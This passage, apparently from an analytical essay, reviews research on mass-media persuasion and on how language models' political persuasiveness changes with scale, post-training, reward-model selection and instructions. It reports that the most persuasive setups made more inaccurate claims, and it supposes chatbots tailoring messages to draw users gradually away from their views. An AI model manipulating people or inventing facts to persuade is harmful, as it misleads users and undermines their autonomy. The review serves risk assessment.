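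The measure describes the average effect of everything people received, so it does not predict what one more message would do. It also depends heavily on estimates of the audience, which are often poor. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula for the measure often overstates the share of people whom a message caused to act.

### Fox News

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996. Neighbouring towns got the channel in different years, partly because local cable companies had limited channel space and reached deals with the network at different times. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used these differences as a natural experiment, comparing how the Republican share of the vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox News by 2000.

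Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where it was available. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked whether these towns had already been moving right and found no sign of it in the elections before Fox existed. They estimate a gain of about 200,000 votes nationwide, probably enough to decide the close 2000 election. Republicans also gained in Senate races that Fox barely covered, so the channel seems to have shifted viewers' general outlook and not just their opinion of one candidate. Part of the gain came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed home.

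The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if rival messages matter. But it did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, even though viewers had years to notice the channel's slant. This counts against a strong version of the vigilance argument.

Their estimate of how many viewers Fox persuaded is very uncertain. If the audience includes everyone who remembered watching in the past week, the channel persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers. If it includes only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch, the figure is 11% to 28%.

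Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as not having Fox News did have it. With better data, the original method gives a smaller effect of 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points. Martin and Yurukoglu also tried a new method, which relies on people watching a channel more when it has a low number in the cable line-up. Channel numbers depended largely on accidents of timing, and local satellite subscribers, who had a different line-up, did not watch more Fox where its cable number was low. A moderately lower number added 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched because of the lower number.

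Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewing and voting to estimate what would have happened without Fox News on cable. The Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because the audience roughly doubled and the channel moved further to the right. They also estimated that a single owner of the three main cable news channels, Fox News, CNN and MSNBC, could have changed the 2008 result by 29 points by switching all three from the slant that most helped Democrats to the one that most helped Republicans. Nobody has observed such a switch, and the figure assumes that voters would keep watching and responding as the model predicts, so it is far weaker evidence than the comparison of channel numbers.

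In the model, Fox had moved so far right by 2008 that moving further would have reduced its influence, because the liberal viewers it might have persuaded would have stopped watching. This limit would matter less to an AI. A television channel has to show everyone the same programme, but a chatbot can start near each user's own opinions and move away from them at whatever speed keeps that person talking.

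### Independent television in Russia

When Russia held its parliamentary election in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared voting in areas with and without NTV's signal, after allowing for other differences between the areas. Where people could watch NTV, the government party's share of the vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined share was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

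This is the clearest support for the cancelling explanation. Where the government had national television to itself, its party did almost nine points better than in areas that also received NTV, the one opposing channel. The comparison is not a randomised experiment, but in a 2009 version of the paper Enikolopov and colleagues also followed individuals. People who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after controlling for how they had planned to vote a month earlier.

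The same version found that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics and on those who got political news elsewhere. It had more effect on retired people, who watched much more television. All three patterns fit Zaller's model, because the people who changed most were those who received the message and had little information to resist it with.

### Radio in Germany before and after Hitler took power

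German radio's political slant reversed in 1933, while who could hear it changed little. Until 1929, the stations broadcast almost no politics. Weimar's democratic governments then began to use them against extremists and kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations and used them in the campaign for the election on 5 March. Hitler, who had never had access to the radio before, spoke on it 16 times in five weeks.

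Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in 958 districts from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, signal strength was unrelated to the Nazi vote. By 1930, Nazi support was growing more slowly where people could receive radio. Without radio, the party would have won 22.3% of the vote that year instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, radio helped the Nazis. They won 43.9% of the vote, but would have won 41.0% if broadcasts had stopped in January. The 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

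The table compares these results with those from other media. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated the American and Russian persuasion rates. Adena and colleagues calculated the German ones, assuming that four voters listened to each registered radio.

| Medium and election | Effect on the vote (percentage points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, United States, 2000 | Republicans +0.4 | 12% |
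| Washington Post, Virginia, 2005 (survey answers) | Democrats +11.2 | 20% |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Opposition +6.3 | 8% |
| Anti-extremist radio, Germany, 1930 | Nazis −4.1 | 37% |
| Nazi radio, Germany, 1933 | Nazis +2.9 | 10% |

The Weimar governments' radio persuaded more of its listeners than the Nazis' did. Adena and colleagues point out that the Nazi campaign was short and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to put people off a party than to win them over to one, because a voter who is put off can stay at home. For NTV, Adena and colleagues cite a persuasion rate of 65% for the message not to vote for the government party, about eight times the rate for winning opposition votes. A persuader who only needs people to withdraw their support may therefore have a much easier task than one who needs their active help.

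Germany had no free elections after the Nazis consolidated their rule, so Adena and colleagues looked at two other signs of support: how many Jews each city's authorities deported before 1942, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans, and how many antisemitic letters readers sent to the Nazi newspaper Der Stürmer. A one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength was associated with about 21% more deportations and 22% more letters in the average city.

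These averages combine opposite effects. In cities where mobs had attacked Jews during the fourteenth-century Black Death, a sign of a long antisemitic tradition, radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community then but no such attack, the same increase in signal went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Adena and colleagues think listeners there recognised the propaganda as false and came to trust the regime less. This result is hard to explain if radio merely told people what they could do without punishment, since that would not have made anyone less willing to denounce a neighbour.

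So even a state with a monopoly of the airwaves could not persuade every audience. Its broadcasts strengthened hatred where it already existed and backfired elsewhere. An AI could avoid some of the backlash by telling different people different things, but it would still have to start from something each person was willing to believe.

### Hitler's speeches and Nazi marches

Many people at the time credited the Nazis' success to Hitler's power as a speaker, and several regional governments banned him from speaking in public. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested this belief. Between March 1927 and March 1933, Hitler made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million. Selb and Munzert matched areas that he visited with similar areas that he did not, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each. They left out neighbouring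 areas, because people there might have travelled to a rally or heard about it from friends.

Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect in every election except the presidential runoff of April 1932. That campaign was unusually short and intense, and its rallies were one-sided. IFLScience, a science news site, puts the gain at one to two percentage points in the places Hitler visited and notes that the 84-year-old incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. But according to Adena and colleagues, Hindenburg had the radio entirely to himself during the presidential campaign, so the exception is weaker evidence for the cancelling explanation than it would be if the whole race had been one-sided.

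This result challenges the belief that a sufficiently gifted speaker can sway a nation, but it does not show that Nazi campaigning as a whole was ineffective. The party held tens of thousands of events before each election, so a visit from Hitler was just one more, much like the seventh leaflet. Newspapers also reported his speeches far beyond the places where he gave them, and a comparison between places can't detect an effect that is the same everywhere.

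*Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about another Nazi method, marches. Some 13,000 people took part in two large marches through Hamburg on 17 and 20 April 1932. The study used police records to trace the routes and compared election results in 622 voting precincts. Nazi support rose by almost two percentage points more along the routes than in the areas furthest from them. Some areas turned against the party after the marches, so the small average again combined larger movements in opposite directions.

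Caprettini and colleagues also found that the effect spread to precincts the marches never reached. They inferred which neighbourhoods had close social ties from the course of the 1918 influenza epidemic, which spread through personal contact. Support later spread in a similar pattern. This indirect influence made up as much as half of the total effect and lasted at least a year. If this is common, studies that compare people who received a message directly with people who did not will underestimate persuasion, because some of the comparison group will have heard the message from friends.

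The Nazis' share of the vote in national elections rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932, even though radio broadcasts worked against the party. During those years, an economic collapse left close to six million people unemployed. The Depression probably made many voters receptive to messages they would have ignored a few years earlier.

### Limits of minds and limits of elections

In a review that tries to unify research on persuasion, the political scientist Druckman separates speakers and listeners from their setting, in which he includes competition. This distinction helps sort the causes of small campaign effects.

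Human psychology makes people resist claims that contradict their firm beliefs. This resistance appeared in responses to both yogurt advertisements and Nazi radio, and an AI would probably meet it everywhere. People also naturally judge a speaker's motives, but this protects them only when they know or suspect what the speaker wants. The strength of both defenses depends on what people already know, and a persuader that many people relied on for information could gradually change what they know.

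Party labels, opponents with similar budgets and voters who have already heard every argument are features of competitive elections. Inattention is partly a feature of those elections and partly a general human limit. Nobody can listen to everything, but how much time people give a particular persuader depends on what else that persuader offers them.

Kalla and Broockman's null result comes from the setting where the electoral causes of small effects are strongest, so we cannot infer from it how far a persuader would get without them. The media studies give a rough idea. Their largest effect on actual votes is the nine points in Russia, and the German estimates are around three or four. Any of these effects could change who governs a country, but they are all far from making a population believe whatever its broadcasters want. Part of the reason may be that a broadcaster sends everyone the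 same message and cannot hear their replies.

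## Do language models become more persuasive as they grow?

Language models can adapt what they write to each person, but the second premise of the ceiling argument is that they become more persuasive only very slowly as they grow. This premise rests mainly on two large studies, one of single written messages and one of conversations. Larger models were more persuasive in both, but the conversation study also tested several other ways to make a model more persuasive, and some of them increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale did.

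### One message from each of 24 models

The experiment behind Bocconi's article about models "hitting the ceiling" used single messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 24 models. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The other two were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading commercial models of early 2024. Their developers keep the sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each and checked that higher guesses gave similar results.

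After its main training, a language model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably follow instructions. Companies fix this with post-training, but each does it differently, so comparing finished products would mix the effect of size with that of post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took each open model as it was before post-training and trained it on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers. They aimed to make the models follow instructions and did not try to make them persuasive.

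Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. In April and May 2024, the researchers tested these 720 messages in an online survey of 25,982 American adults. Each participant was assigned one issue at random. Three-quarters read a message from a model, 5% read a human-written message that had worked in earlier research, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

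A model of average size moved its readers 5.8 points towards its side. The effect rose by 1.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points. Growing tenfold, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, would add about 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 would take 700 billion parameters.

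The largest models fell short of this line. It implies that a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points, but neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a free model with 7 billion. None of the 24 models significantly outperformed the human messages either. When the researchers tried other curves, an S-shaped one that levels off fitted slightly better than the logarithmic one, but they had not planned this comparison in advance.

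Much besides model size also affected persuasiveness. Among models of the same size, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1 point, while individual messages varied by 3.4 points. Some of that spread probably comes from the garbled output of the smallest models. Even so, someone with a cheap model might gain more by testing many of its messages and keeping the best than by paying for a larger one, just as campaigns gain by testing their advertisements.

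### What the larger models did better

To find out why size helped, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on the subject and one for arguing for the assigned side. They also measured its length, vocabulary, readability, and moral and emotional language. Only the three-point score predicted how persuasive a model was. Models that averaged two points or less persuaded nobody, and persuasiveness climbed steeply between 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the relation between size and persuasiveness was close to zero and no longer statistically significant.

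Larger models may therefore have been more persuasive mostly because they were better at writing a coherent message on the assigned subject. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores for this, so a larger model could not score higher.

But the score is crude, because a dull argument and a brilliant one both get three points if they are legible, on topic and on the right side. The data therefore show that basic competence distinguished the more persuasive of these models from the less persuasive, but not whether a much better argument would persuade more people. The researchers also did not assign size or competence at random, so the score may reflect some other quality they did not measure.

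*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), the first version of the paper, reported a "log scaling law" and an "imminent ceiling" on what single messages could gain from larger models. The published version was more cautious. It dropped the word "law", described coherence as only a potential explanation, and said that models "may soon reach an effective ceiling" in this setting. It also warned that a model trained specifically to persuade might do better than any of the 24 models in the study.

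### From messages to conversations

A 200-word message is too short to reveal much of what a capable model can do. A team that included some of the same researchers therefore ran three larger experiments in which people talked with the models. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports 76,977 responses from about 42,000 British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 models.

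The participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view. They then chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

A conversation with GPT-4o moved people's views 2.9 points more than a 200-word text it wrote, which moved them 6.1 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but its studies were much smaller.

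Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by training compute, the number of calculations in a model's main training, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Across 17 models covering a more than ten-thousandfold range of compute, each tenfold increase added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models with identical post-training, the gain was 1.83 points. Both figures are lower than the 2.9 points for single messages, but that figure is per tenfold increase in parameters, and a model can use ten times the compute without having ten times the parameters. The earlier experiment also included some tiny models that could barely write, which probably raised its estimate.

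The researchers found no reliable relation between scale and persuasiveness for commercial models, which their developers post-train extensively. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The table shows the four models from the third experiment. The compute figures are outside estimates because the developers do not publish them.

| Model | Training compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Effect (points) |
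|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | about 12 | 9.1 |

The most persuasive model was among the smallest, and the largest came third. OpenAI had changed only the post-training between the two versions of GPT-4o, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. The researchers' curve predicts a slightly smaller gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

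### Training a model to persuade

The Science experiments tested several of these other inputs directly. The next table compares their gains with the gain from scale. The middle column shows how far the models shifted people's views without each change.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
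| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The persuasion training in the table worked by choosing among possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. A model used to score another model's output like this is called a reward model. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

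The researchers also trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This increased persuasion by only 0.26 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Copying the style of successful conversations apparently helped much less than choosing the right reply at each point in the conversation.

Selection made the most striking difference to a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. The 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that the model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This increase is probably the source of the paper's headline figure that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford press release, *Study reveals how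 conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that very small, widely available models could become as persuasive as huge commercial ones.

That is true of the complete system, but the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o. A much larger model therefore chose the small Llama's replies at every turn, so someone with only a laptop could not simply repeat the result. The experiments did not test whether a small reward model would choose as well.

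Selection helped commercial models much less. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave the judge less to choose between. Suppose the persuasiveness of possible replies follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge always picks the most persuasive one. The best of 12 replies will then beat a random reply by 1.6 points on average. If the standard deviation is only 0.25 points, the gain is 0.4. Increasing the number of candidates from 12 to 20 raises the average gain only from 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations.

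One later experiment seems to contradict the result on imitation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Some of the texts came from a small Llama trained on conspiracy websites, and others from the same model after further training on persuasive arguments. The further training increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to produce more persuasive arguments rather than less persuasive ones, produced no further increase.

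The models' starting points may explain the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues had used the conspiracy material to stop their model from refusing to persuade, and a model trained on rambling web pages can improve more from training on good arguments than an ordinary chatbot can. Their experiment also found that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did. That conflicts with much larger experiments, so theirs is weak evidence against the Science result.

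### Instructions and personal data

For each conversation in the Science experiments, the researchers instructed the model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. The most successful strategy, presenting as many facts and as much evidence as possible, moved people 10.6 points. That was 27% more than the 8.3 points for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, the listen-first method that the Miami canvassers had used with lasting success. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this result is not evidence against deep canvassing by humans, since people may not believe that a machine empathises with them. The Miami canvassers were also trying to reduce a prejudice, whereas most of the 707 issues were questions of policy.

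Personal data made little difference, and no method of using it gained more than one point. The researchers added participants' opinions and reasons to the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such data, and gave the data to the reward model. The later versions also used age, gender, education, party and other details. The small gain fits Coppock and colleagues' finding that campaign advertisements have similar effects on very different voters. If the same arguments work on nearly everyone, a persuader gains little by knowing whom it is talking to.

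But the comparison understates what a model can do with knowledge of a person. The models without personal data could still respond to whatever participants told them in conversation, so the experiment measured only what a short profile added. It did not test an assistant with years of information about someone's finances, friends and worries.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude from these results that near-future gains in persuasion will come more from post-training and instructions than from scale. The evidence for this is better for open models than for commercial ones. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is the largest that the researchers found from a developer's post-training, whereas the 1.6 points for scale is an average over many models. When the researchers trained commercial models to persuade, the models gained 0.6 points, less than the researchers' curve predicts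 for ten times the compute. Even so, post-training is cheap because it does not require a new model.

### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues examined whether the successful methods had something in common. They used GPT-4o to count every checkable claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all, and had professional fact-checkers test its counts on a sample. The strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

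A plausible reason is that most people have heard few of the arguments about most of the 707 policies, so much of the evidence was probably new to them. Participants also reported learning more in the conversations that had more claims. Human persuaders know facts too, but a model can recall, within seconds, dozens that bear on the exact objection a person has just raised.

An experiment with newer models supports the idea that the amount of material matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited some AI systems to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. Without the limit, in an earlier part of the same research, the systems averaged nearly 300 words per message. The restriction reduced their effect by 4.2 points, even though the conversations had just as many turns. Because it changed both length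 and speed, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from each.

The number of claims is only part of the explanation. In the Science experiments, the reward model added about 1.2 claims per conversation to the open models' output. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for less than 0.4 of the 2.3-point gain from using the reward model. The reward model must also have been selecting replies that were better in some other way. Across all conditions, the researchers estimate that the density of claims explains 44% of the differences in persuasiveness.

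Many of the claims were false. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose:

| Change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), told to use facts instead of another strategy | from 78% to 62% |
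| GPT-4.5, the same change, second experiment | from 70% to 56% |
| GPT-4.5, the same change, third experiment | from 82% to 72% |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | down 13 percentage points |
| Reward model, open models | down 2 percentage points |

Being false does not seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. It seems more likely that models run out of solid facts. If there are only five well-established points in favour of a policy, a model that has to produce 25 will start to stretch facts or invent them. The reward model was trained to predict changes of opinion, not to check whether statements were true, so it was not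 designed to prevent this.

The participants could not easily check 25 claims in nine minutes. Most people also know too little about an unfamiliar policy to catch many of the errors through what Mercier calls open vigilance.

Finally, the researchers estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, training, instructions and personal data. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations, then checked their actual effect. These conversations moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the effect was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

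### Newer chatbots against campaign advertisements

None of these experiments compared a chatbot with an actual campaign advertisement. Kalla, whose field experiments with Broockman found almost no effect from late campaign contact, has since made that comparison with two colleagues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2025 in two survey experiments with 19,145 Americans. The chatbots discussed either a $15 minimum wage or whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents.

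Chen and colleagues counted how many participants ended up on the persuader's side, so their results are in percentage points of participants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, a 30-to-60-second video advertisement raised support for the lower fees by 13.5 points. Conversations with the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and each of the four models was more persuasive than the advertisement.

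On the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. Chen and colleagues substituted a result from their earlier research, adjusted for differences between the participants. The adjustment lowered the figure for the advertisement from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The tuition fees advertisement was itself very effective by the standards of political advertising. The presidential advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested in 2016 moved voting intentions by only 0.7 points. Much of the chatbots' success must therefore come from the choice of question, since opinions on tuition fees are easier to change than votes for president. The chatbots also had far more time, and wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation. The comparison shows which format works better on people who pay attention to it, not that a chatbot's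 arguments are better word for word.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four models, three of them newly released, on people who disagreed with the position the model argued. The table shows the average effect across both questions, then the separate effects of a plain instruction to persuade and of an instruction to use facts, which had worked best in the Science experiments.

| Model | Average effect | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
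|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The order was much the same in August, when an earlier Claude came first and Grok 4 was usually last. The developers keep the models' sizes secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much persuasiveness increases with scale. But the order does not follow general ability. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, its developer reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge. Grok 4 was still the least persuasive of the four models.

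The instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect. GPT-5's predecessor, GPT-4.1, had also been less persuasive with the instruction. So the 27% gain from the Science experiments does not hold for every model.

To understand why, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was not correlated with how much people changed their opinions. Calls to action, such as urging someone to phone a state representative, were associated with the largest changes, and GPT-5 made unusually many when given only the plain instruction. Rebutting the participant's views was associated with smaller changes. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person is already being persuaded, or argue harder because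 the person is resisting.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Many of the 707 British issues were obscure, and a fact about an obscure issue is likely to be new to participants. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about the minimum wage, so more statistics may do little to change their minds.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. In 2025 they found that an older model, Claude 3.5, did about as well as human campaign material, and the newer models they have since tested clearly did better. This evidence is only indirect, because they did not test old and new models side by side on the same people, and the new models differ from Claude 3.5 in much more than size.

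### Ability, willingness and size

The clearest claim on the other side comes from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI. Models tried to shift people's opinions on nine controversial topics over several turns of conversation. Models with greater general ability were much more successful, especially advanced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Weaker models more often irritated people and hardened their original views.

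This is evidence against the idea that models have stopped becoming more persuasive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. Reasoning models get much of their ability from post-training, and a developer can make one without adding parameters. Companies improve everything at once, so ability and size often rise together, and comparing finished products cannot show which of them makes a model more persuasive.

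Developers' assessments of single models have the same limitation. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability as "marginally" over its threshold for medium risk, according to *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay about such assessments. OpenAI compared the model's text and voice with those of human writers and speakers, which can show how persuasive the model was but not why.

A model's effect also depends on whether it complies with requests to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary politics, a chatbot declined to take a side in only one conversation.

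This research supports a narrower claim than premise 2. In single messages and short political conversations, a larger model with the same post-training persuades slightly better, by about two or three points for each tenfold increase in size. Better post-training, a well-chosen instruction or a switch from messages to conversation can add as much or more, though not for every model. These inputs also reinforce each other. The instruction to use facts helped the most persuasive versions of GPT more than the older version in the Science experiments, and the small Llama did well only with a large model as its judge. The small gains from size are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI systems as a whole will improve at persuasion.

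## What can a flattening curve tell us about future models?

Both scaling studies found a curve that flattens as models grow, but this doesn't show that persuasion has a ceiling. Some flattening curves rise forever and others level off, and the two kinds look almost the same over the range of models that researchers have tested.

### A logarithm has no maximum

Log scaling means that

effect = a + b × log10(size)

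The logarithm is the number of tenfold steps up from 1, so log10(10) is 1, log10(100) is 2 and log10(1,000) is 3. Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase in size, and a is the effect when size is 1 in the chosen unit.

In the Science experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a conversation with a leading model of early 2025 had an effect of 10.6 points, and that ten times the training compute added 1.59 points. If we count that model's compute as 1, then a is 10.6 and b is 1.59. The last column of the table uses the ends of the confidence interval for b.

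| Training compute | Predicted effect (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | |
| 10 | 12.2 | 11.7 to 12.7 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 12.7 to 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 13.8 to 17.0 |

Each row adds 1.6 points and needs ten times as much compute as the row before. A logarithmic curve has no maximum, so under this formula enough compute would produce an effect of any size. Large effects can still be out of practical reach. An effect of 20 points would take about 800,000 times the compute of early 2025, and one of 30 points would take more than a trillion times.

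However, the formula summarises a range of models and can't hold at every size. It predicts that a model with less than about a five-millionth of the compute would turn people against whatever it argued for, and that a model with enough compute would move people past 100 on a scale that ends there.

Although the curve looks nearly flat when plotted against compute, it rises steadily over time as long as compute keeps multiplying. Suppose developers multiply their compute by the same factor g every year. After t years they have g^t times as much, and log10(g^t) equals t × log10(g), so the predicted effect rises by b × log10(g) every year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the predicted effect rises by 1.59 × 0.60, or about one point a year, and roughly ten points in a decade. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that compute will keep multiplying indefinitely, because each step requires so much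 more hardware than the last.

### A curve with a maximum can look the same

The log-logistic curve, by contrast, levels off:

effect = M / (1 + (c / size)^k)

M is the maximum effect, c is the model size at which the effect is half of M, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. As size grows, (c / size)^k shrinks towards zero and the effect approaches M. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of size.

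The next table compares two made-up curves. One is logarithmic, 3 + 3 × log10(size), with size in billions of parameters. The other is log-logistic, with a maximum of 12 points, c = 10 billion and k = 0.43.

| Parameters | Logarithmic curve | Log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 billion | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| 1 trillion | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| 10 trillion | 15.0 | 11.4 |
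| 100 trillion | 18.0 | 11.8 |

Between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, the two curves never differ by more than 0.3 points, far too little for an ordinary survey experiment to detect. At 100 trillion parameters, they differ by six points and one is still rising.

The real data have the same problem. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted five curves to the average opinions of people who had read each model's messages. They then left out one model at a time, refitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the average opinion for the missing model.

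| Curve | Has a maximum? | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | 1.39 |
| Log-logistic | Yes | 1.40 |
| Logarithmic | No | 1.47 |
| Power law | No | 1.51 |
| Saturating growth | Yes | 3.17 |

The top four curves are nearly tied. The researchers also compared the curves using two standard scores that weigh fit against complexity. The log-logistic curve beats the logarithm by about 9 units on one score, a clear win by common rules of thumb, but by only 1.5 on the other, which penalises complexity more heavily. The worst of the five curves also has a maximum, so curves with a maximum do not generally fit these data better.

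The curves differ much more in their forecasts than in how well they fit the existing data. According to the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 points. With a power law, the gain could be as much as 5 points. The slope from the researchers' main analysis, 2.9 points per tenfold increase, would give 5.8 for the same hundredfold jump. Bocconi University described the gain of less than one point as "hardly a game-changer", which is fair if the log-logistic curve is right. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that the difference between 1 and 5 points can matter a great deal in an election.

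Unlike this unplanned comparison of curves, their main analysis showed no sign of a maximum. Adding squared and cubed terms to let the line bend did not significantly improve the prediction. In the Science experiments, a flexible curve also predicted no better than a straight line against the logarithm of compute. So there is good evidence of roughly logarithmic growth, but only a hint, in one study, that it levels off.

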